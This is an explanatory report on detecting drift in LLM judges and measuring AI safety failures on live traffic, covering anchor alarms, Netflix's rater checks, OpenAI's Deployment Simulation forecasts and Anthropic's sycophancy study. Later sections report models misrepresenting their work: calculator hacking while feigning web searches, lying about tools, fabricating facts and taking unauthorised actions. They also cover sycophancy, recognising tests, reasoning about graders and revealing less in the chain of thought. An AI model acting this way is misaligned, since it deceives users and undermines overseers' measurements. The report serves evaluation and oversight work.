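The anchor alarm is based on the gap between the judge and the human label, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

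gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The gap is 0.5 when the judge's score matches the human label. Before monitoring starts, Li calculates the baseline, which is the average gap over all the anchors. To look for a stricter judge, Li multiplies the wealth of an e-process by 1 + λ(baseline − gap) after each re-scoring, where λ is the size of the bet. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and a new judge scores every anchor 0.25 below its human label. The gap is then 0.375, and with λ = 2, the largest bet the method allows here, the wealth grows by a quarter each time.

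Another e-process tests whether the judge has become more lenient. The judge scores five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and each has two e-processes, making ten in all. The anchor alarm goes off when any of them reaches 100, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. An e-process that grows by a quarter at each re-scoring reaches 100 after 21 re-scorings, or 105 live answers. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the median delay was 120 answers.

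A change in the judge can set off both alarms, in either order. So after a main alarm, the team waits for a fixed number of further answers, called the guard window, before attributing the alarm to the product.

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither goes off | None |
| Only the main alarm goes off | System |
| Only the anchor alarm goes off | Judge |
| Both go off, and the anchor alarm comes first or within the guard window | Judge |
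| Both go off, and the anchor alarm comes after the guard window | System |

### One alarm from start to verdict

In one of Li's runs, the judge switches to a stricter prompt after answer 300, while the product stays the same. The new instructions are to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

By answer 735, the judge has re-scored 87 anchors under the new prompt, and one of the anchor e-processes passes 100. The anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, so the verdict is "judge". The stricter scores also enter the main monitor, whose alarm goes off at answer 1,098, but the verdict stays "judge". Without the anchors, the team would get only this later alarm and would probably look for a fault in a healthy product.

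If the main alarm had gone off at answer 600 instead, a team using a guard window of 50 answers would have wrongly blamed the product at answer 650, before the anchor alarm at 735. With a window of 300, the team would still have been waiting at that point and would have reached the right verdict. A longer window delays the verdict when the product really is worse, but in Li's tests it didn't reduce the number of real declines the monitor identified.

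### How often the verdict was right

For each test, Li built 60 streams of 1,200 answers from stored data, with the change coming after answer 300. Li first ran the tests on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers from AI assistants, then repeated them on summaries of online posts without adjusting any settings. The table shows how many of each test's 60 runs ended with the expected verdict when the guard window was 300.

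| What changed | Expected verdict | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge replaced by a more lenient model | Judge | 60 | 50 |
| Judge given a stricter prompt | Judge | 57 | 60 |
| Stricter prompt and a worse product | Judge | 53 | 60 |
| Worse product only | System | 41 | 56 |
| Nothing | None | 58 | 58 |

Li got the 60 out of 60 result by replaying a single change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 60 random streams, not by testing 60 different updates. Two of the 60 alarms seem to have gone off before the change, since Li's comparison with other detectors puts the detection rate at 97%. The monitor never attributed the new judge's leniency to a change in the product, partly because its main alarm is designed to respond only to falling scores, and the new judge's scores were mostly higher.

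The stricter prompt is a better test because it can set off both alarms. On assistant answers, the verdict was right in 110 of 120 runs. With a guard window of 50, the monitor wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 runs instead of 10. Li counts a "judge" verdict as correct even when the product has also become worse, reasoning that a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The product had also become worse in 53 of the 110 runs with correct verdicts, so a team that gets this verdict should repair the judge and then check the product again.

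Li actually changed the judge but simulated the declines in the product by filling part of the stream with answers that the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge high. The monitor missed about a third of these declines in the assistant answers. Depending on the topic and quality, it detected declines in anywhere from none to all of the runs.

The anchors have to detect a change in the judge faster than the main monitor detects a drop in scores. With 50 anchors, one re-scoring for every 20 live answers and a guard window of 50, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which Li had artificially lowered only the judge's scores. A small anchor set can therefore be worse than none, because it can make the team confident that the product is at fault when the judge has changed.

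Li also ran two common detectors on the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test that raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams did so on 67% of the summary streams. When the judge did change, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms on assistant answers came before the change. Page–Hinkley, which Li calibrated on 60 further unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8%. It also raised an alarm in only 8% of runs with the more lenient judge, so those alarms are no evidence that it could detect that change. It detected the stricter prompt in 65% of runs, compared with 97% for the e-processes. On summaries, it detected the lenient judge in 40% of runs and the stricter prompt in 100%.

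At the prices Li gives, having the strong judge score a million answers costs about $1,560. The full monitor costs about $1,000, including roughly $300 for the anchors, and somewhat more with the wide guard window. A version that costs about $330 misses most declines in the product. These figures exclude the cost of human labels.

### What the anchor alarm can miss

The anchor alarm responds only to changes in the judge's average score, even though the method uses human labels. The labels are the same before and after an update, so they cancel out when the method subtracts the baseline. They speed up detection by making the gaps between the judge's scores and the labels less variable, but the alarm doesn't depend on whether the new judge is closer to the human labels or further from them.

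A new judge can therefore change many individual scores without setting off the alarm if the increases and decreases balance. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash, the average correctness score on the assistant answers fell by only 0.008, although 30% of the individual scores changed. The alarm detected the update from its effect on the scores for other qualities. A team should also count how many anchors get a different score, and compare that number with how many scores change when the same judge scores the anchors twice.

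Drift is even harder to detect when failures are rare. In the earlier example of a chat service, the detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which tripled the estimated rate of harm. Among 200 harmless anchors, the team would expect 0.2 wrong flags before the change and 0.24 after it, so it would almost certainly miss the change. The team could instead re-score 100,000 stored messages and compare the new flags with the old ones. It would find about 20 more flags, and people would need to read only the messages whose flag had changed.

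### When the judge stays the same but the answers change

Frozen anchors can't reveal a loss of agreement. If neither the anchors nor the judge has changed, the judge will give the anchors the same scores as before, apart from random variation, even if it scores new kinds of answers badly.

Suppose users start using a new slang word for a drug, and the judge doesn't recognise it. The judge then passes answers that explain how to make the drug. The anchors are older than the slang, so the judge scores them correctly, and neither of Li's alarms goes off. If the judge instead wrongly marks down a new style of harmless answer, the main alarm may go off while the anchors show no change. Li's rule then gives the verdict "system", although the product is fine. The team needs human labels for current answers to discover either error.

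Kleinkop and colleagues tested whether a team can use such labels to keep a judge's prompt up to date. They used conversations from FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English online-shopping chats that people have rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge predicted the average human rating, from 1 to 5, for each chatbot turn in a stream of 500. At six points in the stream, an automatic procedure could rewrite the judge's prompt using the human ratings so far. They compared this judge with one whose prompt never changed.

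One procedure asks a stronger model to write twelve new scoring guides, or rubrics, tests them and the current one on a small batch of rated turns, and keeps the best. Other procedures revise the instructions after reviewing the judge's mistakes, or add rated examples to the prompt. In the drift test, Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the distribution of human ratings after turn 214. The table shows the median result for two procedures in one of the three kinds of stream, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge.

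| Period | Error with new rubrics | Error with revised instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 55% lower than with the fixed prompt | 57% lower |
| Just after the change | 78% higher | 14% lower |
| After the next re-tuning | 106% higher | 24% lower |
| After the last re-tuning | 36% lower | 19% lower |

Both procedures more than halved the error while the ratings followed their old pattern. After the change, the judge with new rubrics became much worse than an untuned judge, and the next re-tuning didn't help. The schedule may be part of the reason, because at turn 265 the procedure chose new rubrics by testing them on turns 96 to 163, all from before the change. But the other procedure used the same turns and did much better, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

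By the end of the stream, all twelve combinations of judge and procedure that the researchers kept for the drift test had a lower median error than the fixed prompt, though for most the advantage was still smaller than before the change. The size of the gains also depends on the starting prompt, which covers only bias, although the target score appears to average all three ratings. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the judge learning what it was supposed to score.

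The best procedure depended on the judge, and using more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) didn't always improve accuracy. With Gemma 4 as the judge, one procedure used about 18.7 million tokens for 500 turns, or about 37,000 per turn, whereas Li assumes about 630 for a single judge call. A larger version of the same procedure used 26.3 million tokens and was no more accurate.

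The timing of re-tuning also affected the error. In another kind of stream, the new-rubric procedure had an overall error of 0.53 when it re-tuned on the fixed schedule. The overall error was 0.47 when it re-tuned whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4, and 0.56 with a slower trigger, which required the average over the last 50 turns to reach 0.6.

Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback is unrealistically good. The procedure immediately received a human rating for every turn, and a team with that much human feedback wouldn't need a judge. They also created the change themselves and ran each condition only three times on each kind of stream. Their results show that re-tuning can restore agreement or do harm, but not how often either would happen in a real product.

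### Weekly checks by human raters

Netflix collects fresh human labels on a more realistic scale. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes three judges that check short texts explaining why a film or series might suit a viewer. Each judge applies one pass-or-fail criterion. If an explanation fails, the system revises it up to three times and drops it if it still fails.

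Every week, Netflix has at least three people rate each explanation in a sample of about 300. The sample includes explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, with extra weight on newer titles. Including the unpublished explanations that never passed lets Netflix find good ones that the judges wrongly rejected.

Netflix treats the raters' majority verdict as correct and scores the judge and each rater against it. It raises an alert if the judge's score falls more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If raters match the majority on an average of 92% of explanations, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge needs at least 88%. If the next sample is harder and raters average 82%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the judge needs only 72%. This prevents an alert when the cases are hard for people too.

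The rule also makes the limit depend on how consistent the raters are. If two raters match the majority on 92% of explanations and a careless third on 62%, the average falls to 82% and the standard deviation rises to about 17 points. The judge could then pass with less than 50% agreement. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent this.

After an alert, Netflix uses a language model to revise the judge's rubric, drawing on a labelled collection that began with about 900 explanations and grows with each weekly sample. The model bases its revisions on two kinds of error, wrong verdicts and correct rejections made for the wrong reason. The reasons matter because the system passes them on as instructions for revising the explanation. In offline tests, using the reasons helped the judges reject more bad explanations on two of the three criteria, though on one of those they also rejected more good ones.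 On the third, the original rubric already scored close to the maximum.

A person has to review a new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one so that it can switch back. These precautions are sensible, because some of the rewritten rubrics in *PromptOps* performed badly after the ratings changed. The judges stayed within the limit during the five-week online test and no alert occurred, so Netflix has tested the automatic response only offline. The live results therefore don't show whether the system can detect or repair real drift.

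The weekly reviews revealed problems that the agreement figures did not show. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judges. This in effect changes the definitions, so labels that raters gave under the old guidelines may no longer be right.

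Netflix also treats a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the text generator, not the judge, has become worse. A stricter judge would also lower that share, so the inference holds only if a separate check rules this out.

### When raters change their standards

Human standards can also change during grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this in nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets and used a tool to turn their criteria into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often worked out those criteria only by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift.

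Some participants added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two started with the rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke it, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two sometimes marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent labels can still fail to reflect what the rater now thinks.

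The study was small, and no session lasted much more than an hour. Shankar and colleagues suspect that the criteria would keep changing with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, but the study didn't follow anyone for longer. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reported similar changes and raised the question of whether people were revising their standards or only reacting to the particular outputs they saw. A team could test this by giving two groups of raters different samples and comparing the criteria they arrive at.

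Criteria drift can't set off Li's anchor alarm by itself, because neither the frozen labels nor the judge changes. The alarm may go off later, when the team updates the judge to match the new standard, because the improved judge's scores on the anchors have moved away from the baseline. That update is therefore a good time for the relabelling that Li recommends, and the team also needs a new baseline.

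Anchors and fresh samples answer different questions, so a team can learn more from using both.

| Judge's scores on the anchors | Agreement with raters on fresh answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No sign of drift |
| Different | Worse | The judge has changed |
| Different | Same | The judge has changed, with little effect on current answers |
| Same | Worse | The answers or the raters' standards have changed |

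The team can separate the two explanations in the last row by having the current raters relabel the anchors without seeing the old labels. Suppose two raters working at the same time normally disagree on 16 of 200 anchors. If the new labels differ from the old ones on about 20, the raters' standards have probably stayed the same, and the judge is misjudging new kinds of answers. If the labels differ on 60, and nearly all the changes are from "acceptable" to "harmful", the raters have become stricter. The team then has to decide whether to adopt the stricter standard or retrain the raters on the old one.

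## What AI companies measure on live traffic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis and how much an updated model's answers to them improved on earlier ones. It covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which means an attachment to the chatbot that harms a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

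| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Acceptable answers offline, old and new model | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |

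Out of a million people who use ChatGPT in a week, about 700 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1,500 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap. Dividing the suicide figure for messages by the one for users doesn't give the number of such messages per person, because the message count also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

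OpenAI calls these figures its best current estimates and cautions that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. Because such conversations are so rare, its detector has to flag some harmless ones to find a useful share of them. The post doesn't give the detector's error rates, so readers can't correct the figures for those errors.

The falls in undesired responses are harder to interpret than the user counts, because OpenAI gives no starting rates. A 65% fall could be from 30% of answers to 10.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. A team needs the actual rates to set a limit. The comparison also wasn't randomised, and the suicide figure includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced with the new model. During the same period, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

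The offline gains look even larger, but OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all prompts, but on mostly different ones. On a test that contains only the first model's failures, the second will look almost perfect, although it is no better overall. OpenAI's new model may well be better overall, but a rise from 27% to 92% on such a test can't show by how much.

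### What the clinicians' ratings add

OpenAI graded the answers against what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides that describe each kind of sensitive conversation and the answers it wants. It used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance before and after release, so the scores aren't an independent check. If any answer that mentions a crisis line scores well under the guides, the model can learn to mention one in every reply, even when the person needs something else.

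Clinicians can notice such an answer because they judge whether it suits the person in the conversation. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model. But their ratings aren't fully independent of the guides, because they belong to a group of more than 170 clinicians whose work on the project included writing ideal answers, and because outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's definitions.

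The clinicians found smaller falls than the 65% to 80% that OpenAI measured on live traffic. This gap could arise even if OpenAI's automated graders are not too generous, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated comparisons used the version of GPT-5 from August 15. If the same grader found undesired answers in 20% of GPT-4o's responses, 30% of the August model's and 11% of the new model's, the fall would be 63% from the August model but only 45% from GPT-4o. The clinicians also rated difficult conversations, not a sample of ordinary traffic.

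Disagreement among raters can also make a fall in undesired responses look smaller. Suppose each clinician gives the wrong verdict on 15% of responses, independently of the others. Two clinicians will then agree about 75% of the time, within the 71% to 77% that OpenAI reports. If the true share of undesired responses falls from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, these clinicians will record a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction.

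Whether 71% to 77% agreement is good depends on how many responses the clinicians reject. If two raters each mark half the responses as undesired at random, they will agree 50% of the time. If each marks a fifth at random, they will agree 68% of the time, so 71% would be hardly better than chance. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair and acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree about the best response.

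OpenAI could check whether its automated graders score answers too high by having clinicians rate the August model's answers as well, without telling them which model wrote each answer. Grading the same answers automatically would then show whether the automated scores and the clinicians' ratings improve by the same amount.

### Figures that can't be joined into one line

OpenAI expects to keep revising the guides and the measuring tools, and warns that later figures may not be directly comparable with those from October. If the figure for signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, the cause could therefore be a change in the detector or the definition rather than in users.

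Even figures from the same day can differ. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card splits the offline self-harm test into two sets, on which the August model scored 87.4% and 80.5%. The blog post's 77% is lower than both, so it can't be their average, and some part of the test or the grading must have differed.

OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into one for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning against comparing scores with those in earlier cards. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi, an outside reader, complains that such changes make it hard to tell whether a score is good. OpenAI partly addresses this by running older models on the current tests and printing the results side by side. Regrading stored conversations would allow the same comparison for live traffic, if OpenAI's privacy rules let it keep them.

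### Forecasting a release from old conversations

A live measurement can reveal a bad release only after users have received it. Deployment Simulation, a method that Williams and colleagues tested on OpenAI's models, is meant to forecast that measurement before release. It has five steps, which can be illustrated with GPT-5.2 as the model in use and GPT-5.4 as the candidate to replace it.

1. Researchers sample user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message, a part they call the prefix, and remove everything after it.
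2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply to each prefix in an environment that imitates ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers update the list and freeze a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

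Freezing the graders keeps definitions and scoring from changing between the forecast and the outcome, but the forecast can match the outcome perfectly even if a grader misses half of all threats.

The method simulates only one reply, so it can't show how users would react to that reply. A model that slowly draws people into more dangerous conversations could look harmless when it replies partway through conversations users had with its predecessor. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

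Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including hate, emotional reliance and lying about tools. All four releases were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, so the results don't describe the default model in the October post.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

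### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI normally judges a new model's safety partly by testing it on hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Researchers compared this method with a simulation across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

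Extremism accounts for much of that difference. No model failed any of the hard extremism prompts, so this test showed no change in any of the three releases, while the live rate changed each time by a factor of 2.5 to 18. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. When small changes count as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The hard prompts are still useful for testing how a model behaves in rare, dangerous situations, which a random sample may not contain.

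The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation had no overall advantage over it. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Some of the rates show why:

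| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they increased. The scoring rule gives common misbehaviour more weight, so these two results nearly cancelled out, and the large error on calculator hacking counted against the simulation. An earlier analysis had favoured the simulation, partly because of a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The researchers corrected the mistake and reported the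 less favourable result.

They also report that the simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast is always wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories.

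For a release gate, the forecast error on emotional reliance is as worrying as the one on fabricated facts. The forecast was for a slight improvement, but the observed rate was two and a half times GPT-5.2's. This result is consistent with the 80% fall in the October post, which concerned a different model and only conversations with signs of reliance. Later models may not keep an improvement made in an earlier one.

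### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found this before release, even though nobody had been looking for it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the audit with hindsight.

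The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change forecast of 11.0 was too low by a factor of about three. If OpenAI had set a limit of 20, GPT-5.4 would have passed easily in the simulation and then exceeded it in use. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large restrict how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

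OpenAI found no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. An earlier version of the simulation badly undercounted this behaviour. OpenAI had changed the simulation since GPT-5.4, so it may no longer undercount, but only measurements on live traffic could confirm that the calculator hacking has stopped.

The audit also needs enough cases to detect a behaviour. It found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations after release. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. For known kinds, OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method could therefore miss a disastrous behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations.

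### Where the forecasts go wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from ChatGPT, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 in the simulator, this time on prefixes from its own real conversations.

Suppose the original simulation forecasts a rate of 10 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 20, and the live rate is 40. The two simulations differ only in their prefixes, so the change in conversations doubled the rate. The second simulation and the live measurement differ only in the environment, so that difference doubled it again. If the live rate had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have matched the live rate despite both.

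In the real data, a perfectly simulated environment would have cut the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch came mainly from software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. But tools are still hard to simulate because a web search, for example, may return different results a month later.

The conversations still affect the rates. In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. A team that compares the week before a launch with the week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. The researchers suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks.

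OpenAI has since changed how it reports the forecasts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared two simulations, one with the new model and one with GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in disallowed mental health responses. It tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so ten unchanged categories can produce about one false signal.

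When the same simulator ran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misrepresenting completed work. The fifth step of the method failed for that release, because OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the live rates. Keeping an unchanged copy of the old measuring software would help with such checks, which OpenAI says it will prioritise making possible in future system cards.

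Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they edit files and run commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the result of each command, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past results. When a judge had to pick the real run from a real and a simulated one, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time if the simulating model lacked these aids and 49.5% if it had them. Guessing would give 50%. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge chose the simulated run 42% of the time.

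The simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that users hadn't authorised, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when employees used the model. OpenAI forecast about 53% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for Sol. It regards this as evidence about internal use, which differs from customer use.

### When a model recognises a test

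A model that behaves better in tasks it identifies as tests will make a guardrail metric look too good. If it misreports its work in 2% of ordinary tasks but only 0.5% of tasks it identifies as tests, a test suite that it always recognises will give a rate of 0.5%. The rate can also fall from one model to the next because the newer model is better at recognising tests.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or tests. It classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, whether they covered mathematics, programming or deception. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The conventional tests often had features that made them easy to identify, such as exam-style questions. Some of the misclassified real conversations came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school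 assignments.

But a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily reason about being tested during the test. The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found these in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Most of the 26.8% comes from one large test about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 44%. In 13 of the 15 scheming tests, the rate was 4% or less.

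The researchers also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the answer. It appeared in 62% of runs on the scheming tests and 76% of runs on tests for reward hacking, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. Another model read the reasoning and judged that metagaming often influenced what GPT-5.2 did in the scheming and reward hacking tests. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of this source of error for ordinary chat, but companies still need constructed tests for dangerous situations that ordinary users rarely bring up.

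Several of OpenAI's metrics also depend on what the model writes in its chain of thought. For example, the grader for fabricated facts flags an answer when the chain of thought indicates that the model knew the information wasn't true. If a later model fabricates just as often but its chain of thought no longer indicates this, the measured rate will fall.

This problem may already affect the forecast for Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The graders in the coding simulation judged misbehaviour by reading that reasoning, so some of the 53% fall in serious flags could come from Astra revealing less. In simulated workplaces, Astra caused harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of runs without special instructions, compared with 18.8% for Sol. That suggests a real improvement, although a model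 might recognise those workplaces as tests.

### Sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often the company's chatbot, Claude, is sycophantic when people ask what they should do in their own lives. Researchers randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier found that roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, asked for personal guidance.

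Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, graded the conversations. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

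Relationship questions made up 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic chose that topic for further training. If their share of guidance conversations doubled to 24%, that change alone would raise the overall sycophancy rate from 9% to about 11%.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back in roughly 16% of conversations, so the average should be about 10%, which doesn't quite match the overall rate. The difference is small, but a team with a limit of 9.5% would need to know which figure to use.

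Anthropic then used the patterns it had found to write artificial conversations for training. It tested the new models by having them pick up partway through real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, as if the new models had written the earlier replies. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

This result doesn't show that the live rate of 25% has halved, because the test contains only conversations in which older models failed and which users had chosen to share through a feedback button. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models. The grader is a Claude model too, so it may miss the same flattery as the models it grades. Anthropic's researchers checked some of its grades by hand, but only on a small set of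 conversations that users had agreed to share.

These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's because Anthropic filtered for unique users, whereas OpenAI's simulation samples messages. Anthropic's 9% is also a share of guidance conversations only. As a share of all conversations in the filtered sample, it is about 0.5%.

Another study of Claude shows how much the measured rate depends on the category chosen. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It reports signs of severe user vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300. These are rates of risk, and actual harm was less common. Software development accounts for about 40% of use but little of this risk.

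### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's October measurements or Anthropic's sycophancy study, because the conversations are private. But they can run a version of Deployment Simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested how well this works. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the failure rates with those on live traffic.

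The estimates were accurate enough to rank failures roughly from common to rare, but not to enforce a limit. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. In the main paper, which used three of the models, WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. They also showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one.

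Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. WildChat's small number of agentic tasks is the more serious problem. In the six categories closest to such tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

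OpenAI's researchers also had the advantage of running the models with the same safeguards as the live product, so their WildChat results describe the whole system. An outsider who connects to a model directly may lack the product's system prompt or some of its filters, and could measure a different failure rate on the same conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out favouritism. Only OpenAI's models had live rates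 to check the estimates against.

Neither OpenAI's October post nor Anthropic's guidance study mentions a law requiring the company to publish its rates, though one may exist. The two companies used different categories, units and graders, so even if both sets of figures are accurate, they don't show which chatbot fails its users more often.

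## How safety classifiers are re-tuned after release

A company can reduce the harm that reaches its users by changing either the model or the safety classifier that screens users' messages and the model's answers. Companies often adjust the classifier several times after a release, usually under pressure from users whose harmless requests it has blocked.

### What a threshold trades

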